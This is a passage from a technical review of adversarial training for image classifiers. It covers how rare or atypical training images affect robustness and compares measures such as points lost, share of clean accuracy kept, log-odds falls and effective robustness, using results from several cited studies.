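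The hardest images came mostly from certain classes, so dropping them also changed the balance of the training set. With TRADES, dropping the hardest 10% overall raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, but dropping the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%. When Lee and colleagues ranked images by consistency score, which is closer to Feldman's measure, robust accuracy was 54.25% after dropping images overall and 53.97% after dropping them by class. Differences this small could be chance, since repeated runs in Zhang, Hong and Zhao's *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2023) typically vary by 0.2 to 0.3 points. These results are weak evidence that rare images within a class harm the typical ones.

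### Lee and colleagues' analysis

Lee and colleagues first ask why attacks make hard images disproportionately harder. In a simple linear classifier, a training image's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class. If a hard image is one unit from the boundary, an easy one is five units away, and an attack moves both one unit closer, the probability of the wrong class rises from 27% to 50% for the hard image but only from 0.7% to 1.8% for the easy one. Hard images therefore have more effect on adversarial training than on ordinary training.

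They then model what the network learns from hard images. The label y is +1 or −1, and the inputs have three kinds of feature:

- a robust feature, with average ηy;
- many weak features, with average βηy, where β is less than 1;
- a memorisation feature, which only hard images have.

An attack can shift each feature by ε, which is larger than βη but smaller than η, so it can reverse the weak features but not the robust one. Hard images have no robust feature, and their memorisation feature averages ηy on training images but only βηy on new ones.

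Adversarial training gives no weight to the weak features. With m normal and n hard training images, it divides the weight between the robust feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio m to n. Adding hard images therefore shifts weight away from the robust feature and lowers both clean and robust accuracy on new normal images. On new hard images, clean accuracy rises with n because the memorisation feature still points slightly in the right direction, but robust accuracy falls because an attack makes that feature point in the wrong direction.

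The model reproduces the pattern in the experiments, but it largely assumes the result it is meant to explain, that memorised features are robust in training and fragile afterwards. The harm to accuracy on normal images also depends on a constant that the classifier adds to its score. The two classes are symmetric, so the best constant is zero, and the number of hard images then has no effect on that accuracy. Even with a nonzero constant the effect is small. If one training image in ten is hard, the weight on the robust feature falls by only 0.6%.

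### Which images robust training leaves unfitted

Xu and colleagues' networks fitted nearly all of their atypical training images, but Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training can leave many such images unfitted. They trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks that limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. A network trained without attacks classified 99.98% of the training images correctly, while networks trained against weaker and stronger attacks classified 97.23% and 86.03% correctly. Test accuracy on clean images fell from 95.25% to 92.77% and 81.62%.

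Sanyal and colleagues found that the training images an adversarially trained network got wrong, but an ordinary one got right, had higher memorisation scores than other images of their class. They also found pairs of similar training and test images that the ordinary network classified correctly and the robust one did not. They concluded that robust training fails to fit rare images as well as mislabelled ones, which lowers clean accuracy on similar test images. This agrees with Feldman's account, but they searched for the pairs by hand. As with private training, a network that fits fewer images may also simply miss the hardest ones first.

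Their evidence on wrong labels is less clear than they suggest. They gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, or 9,000 images, of which about 8,100 would have received a wrong label. The adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them with random labels. It had therefore fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

Xu and colleagues deliberately trained until the network fit the training data almost completely, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. How a network handles tail images in adversarial training seems to depend on how long it trains and on the attack.

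### Giving tail images less weight

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Benign Adversarial Training, reduces the influence of atypical images that look like another class. If the network misclassifies the attacked copy of an atypical image, the method multiplies that image's loss by e^(−αq), where q is the highest probability the network gives any wrong class. With α = 1 and q = 0.8, the image's loss is 45% of its normal value. An additional loss term keeps the features of typical images from different classes apart.

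On CIFAR-100 with α = 1, this raised clean accuracy on atypical test images from 29.5% to 36.3%, compared with plain adversarial training at its most robust point. Robust accuracy rose only from 7.7% to 8.7% on atypical images and stayed at about 59% on typical ones. The method recovers some of the clean accuracy that early stopping would lose, but it does not make the tail robust.

Lee and colleagues keep every image but soften the labels of hard ones. Ordinary training pushes the network towards full confidence in the given label. Their method lowers the target confidence as images get harder, from 100% for the easiest CIFAR-10 image to 50% for the hardest. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Softening every label by the same amount, with about the same average target, gave only 51.99%. Both the easier and the harder classes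 gained. Hard images evidently contain something useful for robustness when the network does not have to fit their labels completely. The simple model, in which hard images have no robust feature, cannot explain this.

During training, Zhang and colleagues maintain 2,048 prototypes, points in the network's feature space that represent common kinds of image. An image far from every prototype counts as atypical. They give its clean copy more weight and its attacked copy less, reasoning that memorising rare images helps clean accuracy but harms robustness. The table compares the three methods with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

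| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (α = 1) | 56.9% → 59.5% | 23.6% → 24.3% | AutoAttack |
| Lee and colleagues | 62.88% → 62.95% | 27.36% → 29.33% | adaptive auto attack |
| Zhang and colleagues | 56.13% → 56.39% | 27.09% → 30.47% | PGD |

The rows use different networks and attacks, so their gains are not directly comparable. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, the ranking of methods changed with the attack. GAIRAT, which unlike their method gives more weight to images near the boundary, beat plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under PGD, by 57.46% to 55.72%. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT fell to 41.39%, against 52.51% for plain adversarial training and 53.92% for Zhang and colleagues' method. They report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether their method's gain came from tail or typical images.

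Sanyal and colleagues also tried giving the network more information about subpopulations. They trained one network on CIFAR-100's 100 detailed classes and added up its scores within each of the 20 broad classes. At every attack strength tested, it made fewer errors than a network trained directly on the broad classes. Neither network had adversarial training. Separate labels may therefore help a network learn robust features for each kind of image. However, every detailed class has 500 training images, so the experiment does not show that this would work for a subpopulation with only one.

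## Comparing robustness between groups with different clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are far less accurate on tail images than on typical ones, whether or not the images have been attacked. A group's robust accuracy may be low because attacks do more damage to it, or because the network was often wrong about it before any attack. Separating these explanations requires a measure of robustness that accounts for clean accuracy. Several such measures exist, but they differ on which group is less robust when applied to Xu and colleagues' figures.

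### Three measures, two answers

For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues report rounded accuracies of 85% clean and 44% robust on typical test images, and about 40% clean and 10% robust on atypical ones. The table compares the groups in three ways. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.73 at 85% and −2.20 at 10%.

| Measure | Typical | Atypical | Group that looks less robust |
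|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 41 | 30 | typical |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 52% | 25% | atypical |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.98 | 1.79 | typical, slightly |

The four accuracies come from two networks with slightly different training sets. Xu and colleagues also report exact figures for both groups under seven versions of adversarial training. In all seven, accuracy falls by more percentage points on the typical images, but the atypical images keep a smaller share of their clean accuracy. In log-odds, accuracy falls further on the typical images in six versions, by 0.16 to 0.34, and equally on both groups in the seventh.

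Differences of this size in log-odds are hard to distinguish from chance. Feldman and Zhang's comparable list of affected CIFAR-100 test images contained 888 images. In a group of that size, a robust accuracy of 10% has a standard error of about 1 point, or 0.11 in log-odds. The seven versions also share the same test images, so their results are not independent.

### What each measure assumes

Points lost are the correct answers per 100 images that an attack turns into errors, so a group with 40% clean accuracy can lose at most 40 points. An attack that succeeded on every image would reduce both groups to zero accuracy, but the typical group would lose 85 points and the atypical group 40, so the typical group would look about twice as fragile.

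The share of clean accuracy that a group keeps under attack is the chance that a correctly classified image survives, provided that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies how attacks proceed step by step and similarly includes only images that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Comparing groups by this share assumes that their correct answers are equally secure. But if a network gets only 40% of a group right, many of those answers are probably correct by a small margin, so a harder group tends to keep a smaller share even if the attack does the same thing to every image.

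The log-odds measure can be justified with a model of each image's margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network is right when the margin is positive. Suppose the margins in a group follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with mean μ and spread s. The group's accuracy is then 1/(1 + e^(−μ/s)), and its log-odds are μ/s. An attack that lowers every margin by a lowers the log-odds by a/s, whatever the clean accuracy was. Equal falls in log-odds therefore mean that the attack lowers both groups' margins by the same amount relative to their spread. On this assumption, an atypical group that started at 40% and had the same fall in log-odds as the typical group would have ended at 8.5%, close to the reported 10%. Real margins may not follow a logistic distribution, and an attack may lower some images' margins much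 more than others.

All three measures fail near the floor of accuracy. The undefended network in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* classified none of 10,000 attacked images correctly at either of two attack sizes, so the results cannot show that the larger attack was stronger. The 0% that Lee and colleagues report for hard images left out of training does not show how close the network came to classifying those images correctly. At 0%, the share kept is zero whatever the clean accuracy, and the log-odds are minus infinity. Researchers can avoid this problem by also using smaller attacks, or by measuring the smallest perturbation that changes each answer. With common corruptions, the floor is usually the guessing rate, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. The share kept is then no longer a survival rate, because a network may get a damaged image right by luck after getting the clean one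 wrong.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with the same problem when comparing networks. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and objected that researchers often credit a method with improving robustness when it has only improved accuracy in general. Their example uses a standard test set and a shifted one, whose images were gathered or altered differently. One network scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second network does better on the shifted images but loses 14 points where the first loses 5, and Taori and colleagues call the first more robust. The first network is also more robust when measured by the share of accuracy kept (94% against 84%) or the fall in log-odds (0.29 against 1.04).

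They then ask what shifted accuracy one would expect from a network's standard accuracy. They fit a baseline β to 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, and define the effective robustness of a network f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose that ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% score 82%. The first network in the example then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second of −6.

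The baseline is a straight line in log-odds:

ln(β/(1 − β)) = w × ln(x/(1 − x)) + b

where x is the standard accuracy, and w and b come from the fit. A straight line in plain percentages could predict accuracies above 100%. In log-odds the line explained nearly all the variation between networks on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set (r² = 1.00), and less on a small set of video frames (r² = 0.83). Other researchers use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations at which a normal curve reaches it. The two scales behave similarly in the middle range and differ most near 0% and 100%.

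Comparing plain falls in log-odds, as in the table above, assumes that the slope w is 1. If the true slope is different, a fall of 1.98 is not equally bad for a group with 85% clean accuracy and a group with 40%.

A method can raise a network's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. On one test of consistency between video frames, adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than expected, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they started from a much lower clean accuracy, and the ResNet50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

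#### Networks trained on different data

The baseline depends on which test set counts as standard. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. The YFCC networks looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when the baseline was based on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet networks looked more robust when it was based on accuracy on YFCC images. A network does poorly on a standard test set unlike its training data, so its predicted accuracy under shift is low and its actual accuracy looks impressive by comparison.

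Their correction predicts shifted accuracy from two standard accuracies, x and y, one for each source of training data:

ln(β/(1 − β)) = w₁ × ln(x/(1 − x)) + w₂ × ln(y/(1 − y)) + b

They tried this on 148 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of the two. When they measured effective robustness using one standard test set, the ImageNet networks averaged 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set. When they used two standard test sets, the average was 0.6 points.

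The correction matters for experiments on the tail because they often compare networks trained with and without tail images. Clean accuracy on typical images alone is a poor baseline for both kinds of network, so a fair comparison would need clean accuracy measured separately on typical and tail test images.

### Comparing with a reference network

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who in 2019 published ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test set with common corruptions, also defined a relative corruption error. For each kind of damage, it takes the rise in a network's error from clean to damaged images and divides it by the rise for a fixed reference network, the early image classifier AlexNet:

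relative corruption error = (E_damaged − E_clean) / (E_damaged − E_clean for the reference)

The numerator of relative corruption error is the number of points lost, so relative corruption error is also sensitive to clean accuracy. Calculating it for each subset would show whether a network is unusually fragile on tail images compared with the reference, but not whether tail images are more fragile than typical ones. If the network and the reference both lost 30 points on tail images and 41 on typical images, the relative corruption error would be 1 for both groups.

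Hooker and colleagues normalised class accuracy in two ways in their work on pruning. They started by assuming that pruning leaves the ratio of class accuracy to overall accuracy unchanged, but their significance test uses the difference between the two. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 72.60%. If the unpruned networks score 40% on a class, the ratio rule predicts that its accuracy will fall to 37.9% after pruning, while the difference rule predicts 35.9%. The two rules disagree most about classes whose accuracy is far from the average.

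On ImageNet-C, Hooker and colleagues divide the pruned networks' change in accuracy by the unpruned networks' accuracy on the same kind of damage. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by 40.11% on images with shot noise (the speckle of photographs taken in low light) and by 7.73% on brightened images. The same calculation gives a fall of 5.3% on clean images, so most of the loss on brightened images is what we would expect from the clean loss.

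Shot noise clearly harms the pruned networks more than the unpruned ones, but a relative measure exaggerates the effect when accuracy starts low. Pruning lowers clean accuracy by 0.22 in log-odds. If the unpruned networks classified 30% of the noisy images correctly, the same fall in log-odds would by itself be a 14% relative loss in accuracy.

### A proposal: one curve for each subset

Effective robustness compares networks on the same images, so it needs adapting to compare groups of tail and typical images. The adaptation below is a proposal that none of these studies used in this form.

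1. Define the tail and typical groups without using any network's accuracy.
2. Train many networks by the same method, varying something that changes clean accuracy, such as the amount of data or the width of the network.
3. Measure clean and robust accuracy separately on each group's test images.
4. Fit one curve of robust against clean accuracy for each group, in log-odds.
5. Compare the heights of the curves at clean accuracies that both groups reach.

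If the tail curve lies below the typical one, tail images are less robust than typical images at the same clean accuracy. If the curves coincide, the tail's lower clean accuracy explains its lower robust accuracy.

The closest precedent is Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet photographs from the images in a shifted test set, such as sketches, and used it to separate the shifted images that could have come from ImageNet from those that could not. They measured effective robustness on each part and found that pre-training on other data helped much more with sketches and artistic renditions unlike anything in ImageNet. However, they divided the images by resemblance to the training data rather than by difficulty for the networks under test, and they did not ask whether one part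 is more fragile.

The relationship between two accuracies may not be a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 networks on each of six datasets and found that accuracy on a minority group closely follows accuracy on the majority, but along a curve. The curve bent most where an irrelevant feature, such as an indoor background, was correlated with the label, and less where the minority was merely rare. In some ranges, minority accuracy fell steadily as majority accuracy rose. They did not study attacks, but their results are a reason not to extend a line beyond the data.

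Xu and colleagues' figures can't be used to compare robustness between typical and atypical images at equal clean accuracy. Across their seven versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy ranges from 85% to 92% on typical images and from 25% to 40% on atypical ones, so any such comparison would be extrapolation.

Their results also show why the method and the stopping rule have to stay fixed. Late in plain adversarial training, overall clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point while robust accuracy fell by more than five, so robust accuracy does not always rise with clean accuracy across networks stopped at different times.

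### A worked comparison with rare classes

Rare classes allow a rough test because researchers set their frequency. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, trained ResNet18 networks on versions of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. In the main version, the largest class has ten times as many training images as the smallest. They report clean accuracy and accuracy under a PGD attack for all 100 classes and, in columns marked "T-", for the ten rarest. Their method first trains a teacher network on a class-balanced sample, then trains the final network to match the teacher.

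Averaged over five runs, that method reaches 46.35% clean and 22.31% robust accuracy overall, and 38.38% clean and 17.84% robust accuracy on the ten rarest classes. The overall figures include those ten classes, and CIFAR-100's test set has 100 images per class, so the other 90 classes have 47.2% clean and 22.8% robust accuracy.

| Measure | Other 90 classes | Rarest 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 24.4 | 20.5 |
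| Share of clean accuracy kept | 48.3% | 46.5% |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.11 | 1.05 |

The measures disagree about the direction, as they did for typical and atypical images, but the differences are much smaller. The ten rarest classes have 1,000 test images between them, which gives their robust accuracy a standard error of about 1.2 points. Keeping the same share as the other classes would have put it at 18.5%, and falling equally far in log-odds at 17.1%. The observed 17.84% is compatible with both. (Across the five runs it varied by only 0.11 points, but repeated training on the same test images does not capture the luck of which images are in the test set.)

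Comparing the groups at equal clean accuracy requires networks on which the common classes do worse or the rare classes do better. Cho and colleagues also trained networks with the largest class 5, 20 and 50 times the size of the smallest, which gives four points on each curve. The figures for the other 90 classes are again calculated from the overall results.

| Largest class ÷ smallest | Other 90: clean | Other 90: robust | Rarest 10: clean | Rarest 10: robust |
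|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51.5% | 24.5% | 44.0% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 47.2% | 22.8% | 38.4% | 17.8% |
| 20 | 43.6% | 20.4% | 33.2% | 13.3% |
| 50 | 40.7% | 17.9% | 14.8% | 5.2% |

Both groups have data between 40.7% and 44.0% clean accuracy. Linear interpolation between neighbouring points gives the rarest classes a robust accuracy of 19.1% at 40.7% clean accuracy, compared with 17.9% for the other classes. At 44.0% clean accuracy, the figures are 20.9% and 20.7%. The rare classes are therefore no less robust than the others at equal clean accuracy in this experiment.

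This is weak evidence because the overlap is narrow and rests on few networks. The "other" classes also include many that are nearly as rare as the rarest ten, especially at a ratio of 50.

Matching across training methods leads to the opposite conclusion. In Cho and colleagues' main comparison, networks trained with TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training, have overall clean accuracies of 38.8% and 38.6%, almost the same as the 38.4% on the rarest classes. Their robust accuracies are 19.1% and 19.9%, which would make the rare classes 1 to 2 points less robust. But these variants have higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training, so this is a comparison between training methods as much as between groups of images.

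### Selection effects

The gap in the share kept differs greatly between the two studies. In Cho and colleagues' main comparison, the rarest classes keep 1 to 5 points less than the others under all eight methods. Xu and colleagues' atypical images keep 33 to 43 points less than the typical ones. Some of the difference may arise because rare classes with dozens of training images are not the same as rare kinds of image within a class. But Xu and colleagues also used networks' behaviour to choose both groups, and included typical images only if ordinary networks classified them with at least 80% accuracy.

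In the margin model, such a filter can change measured robustness even though the network and the attack stay the same. Take a group with an average margin of 1 and a spread of 1, and an attack that lowers every margin by 2. Clean accuracy is 73% and robust accuracy is 27%, so the group keeps 37% of its clean accuracy and falls by 2 in log-odds. Testing only the images that the network gets right raises clean accuracy to 100% and robust accuracy to 37%. The share kept is the same, but the fall in log-odds is now infinite. Testing only images with a margin above 1, which is closer to the 80% rule, raises the share kept to 54%. Filtering for high clean accuracy can therefore make typical images look more robust by one measure and less robust by another.

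The reverse happens when researchers collect images that a network gets wrong. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet50 score close to chance (0.5%) on it. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 on ImageNet-A, so the images are hard mainly for networks like the one used to select them.

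Hooker and colleagues also report that pruning a ResNet50 greatly increases its sensitivity to ImageNet-A. That dataset consists of images that a ResNet50 misclassified, so the unpruned network's accuracy on it is already low, and a small absolute loss looks large in relative terms. It would be fairer to choose the images with one set of networks and measure robustness with another, preferably of a different design.

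#### When "tail" means "low accuracy"

Matching on clean accuracy does not work if the definition of a tail image already depends on accuracy. An image's memorisation score is nearly one minus its held-out accuracy, so high-score and low-score images almost never have the same held-out accuracy, and the few pairs that match are mostly images with inaccurate scores. The same problem applies to the hard images of Lee and colleagues, who chose them by a network's errors.

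Xu and colleagues chose atypical test images by influence. This is less circular, because a network can classify such an image reliably once it has trained on the right example. But if that example's influence on the image is above 0.15, networks trained without it will still classify the image correctly less than 85% of the time.

Rarity therefore needs a definition that does not depend on accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* gives one based on extreme noise, but nobody can directly observe the noise in a photograph. Counts, such as the number of training images of a class, a species or a camera angle, are easier to use.

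Counts alone do not separate rarity from difficulty, because the rare species may also be hard to recognise. The cleanest design, also a proposal, would pick at random which kinds of image to make rare, train networks with 1, 5, 50 or 500 examples of each kind, and test them on the same images every time. Differences between groups would then come from rarity and chance.

### Total and direct effects of rarity

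There is a serious objection to adjusting for clean accuracy when comparing groups of images. Taori and colleagues call it a confounder, something that distorts a comparison and that researchers should hold fixed. That is reasonable when comparing the robustness of two networks, but a group's low clean accuracy is probably a result of its rarity. A network that has seen few examples of a group makes more mistakes on clean images and, partly for that reason, more mistakes on attacked ones. Holding clean accuracy fixed therefore leaves out part of the harm that rarity does.

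The total effect of a cause includes everything it brings about, while its direct effect is the part that remains when an intermediate result is held fixed. In the long-tailed CIFAR-100 networks, the rarest classes' robust accuracy falls from 20.9% to 5.2% as the ratio of class sizes rises from 5 to 50. This is close to the total effect of making those classes rarer, though the rest of the training set shrinks as well. The direct effect, with clean accuracy held fixed, is about zero in the narrow range where the curves overlap. Reporting only the comparison at equal clean accuracy would therefore leave out the loss of three quarters of these classes' robust accuracy as they became rarer.

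Cho and colleagues' theory contains the same pattern in exact form, although they do not present it that way. Their inputs have n features, each with an average of η in the common class and −η in the rare one, and a standard deviation of 1. The common class is r times as frequent. An attacker can shift every feature by ε, which is less than η. The classifier with the lowest overall robust error has these accuracies on the rare class, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve:

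- clean accuracy = Φ(√n η − b)
- robust accuracy = Φ(√n (η − ε) − b)
- with b = ln r / (2√n (η − ε))

Rarity enters only through b, which lowers both clean and robust accuracy for the rare class. On the probit scale, the gap between the two accuracies is √n ε for any r, and it is the same for the common class, where b has the opposite sign. With the paper's illustrative values (n = 2, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 5), the attack reduces accuracy from 99.5% to 96.7% for the common class and from 61% to 33% for the rare class. The rare class does much worse, but the two classes are equally robust by the probit measure.

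In log-odds, the common class would even look less robust than the other class, with a fall of 1.8 against 1.1, because log-odds change faster than probits near 100%. The two scales usually agree, but the choice between them can determine which group looks more robust when one group's accuracy is close to 100%, as it sometimes is for Xu and colleagues' typical images.

The theory also shows a harm that disappears when one controls for clean accuracy. With the same values, a classifier that minimises clean error gets 80% of the rare class right on clean inputs and 55% under attack, while the robust classifier gets 61% and 33%. Optimising for robustness therefore makes the rare class less robust. Cho and colleagues found the same reversal on a long-tailed CIFAR-10 with weak attacks of 2 brightness levels, where ordinary training gave better robust accuracy on tail classes than adversarial training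 did. A measure that starts from each network's own clean accuracy does not count the drop in clean accuracy as a harm.

Bunzel (2026) makes a related complaint in *VanillaBench* that papers on defences report the clean and robust accuracy of the defended network but rarely what an undefended network would score. Across 38 defended CIFAR-100 networks published since 2019, clean accuracy averages 66.6% and robust accuracy 32.1%. Undefended networks of the same or a similar design average about 17 points more on clean images, and the gap rises to 29 points against the best undefended network of any design.

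Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy more on tail images than on typical ones. Feldman and Zhang's ordinary networks correctly classified 72% of their 888 affected CIFAR-100 test images, while Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks correctly classified 25 to 40% of a similar set. The two sets and networks are not identical, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But a robustness comparison that starts from 40% clean accuracy leaves out the accuracy already lost to adversarial training.

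### Which question needs which measure

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often will the classifier be wrong about a rare group under attack? | robust accuracy on that group, uncorrected |
| How many correct answers does the attack destroy? | points lost |
| If the classifier is right about an image, how likely is an attack to change that? | share of clean accuracy kept |
| Are tail images more fragile than their clean accuracy predicts? | curves for each group, compared at equal clean accuracy |
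| How much does rarity itself lower robust accuracy? | the same images, tested after training with different numbers of examples |
| Does a defence help the tail? | effective and relative robustness on the tail, with an undefended network for reference |

Uncorrected robust accuracy is the right figure for deciding whether to use a classifier, since knowing that the errors were predictable doesn't help a person from a rare group. If the test set is itself imbalanced, an overall average would mostly reflect the common classes. *TAET* (2025) proposes reporting "balanced robustness" for long-tailed data, by analogy with balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

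Comparisons at equal clean accuracy matter more to researchers looking for a mechanism. If the curves coincide, anything that raises clean accuracy on the tail, such as collecting more examples of rare groups, should raise robust accuracy there about as much as it does elsewhere. If the tail curve is lower, something else makes rare images fragile. The network might, for example, recognise them by details an attacker can easily change.
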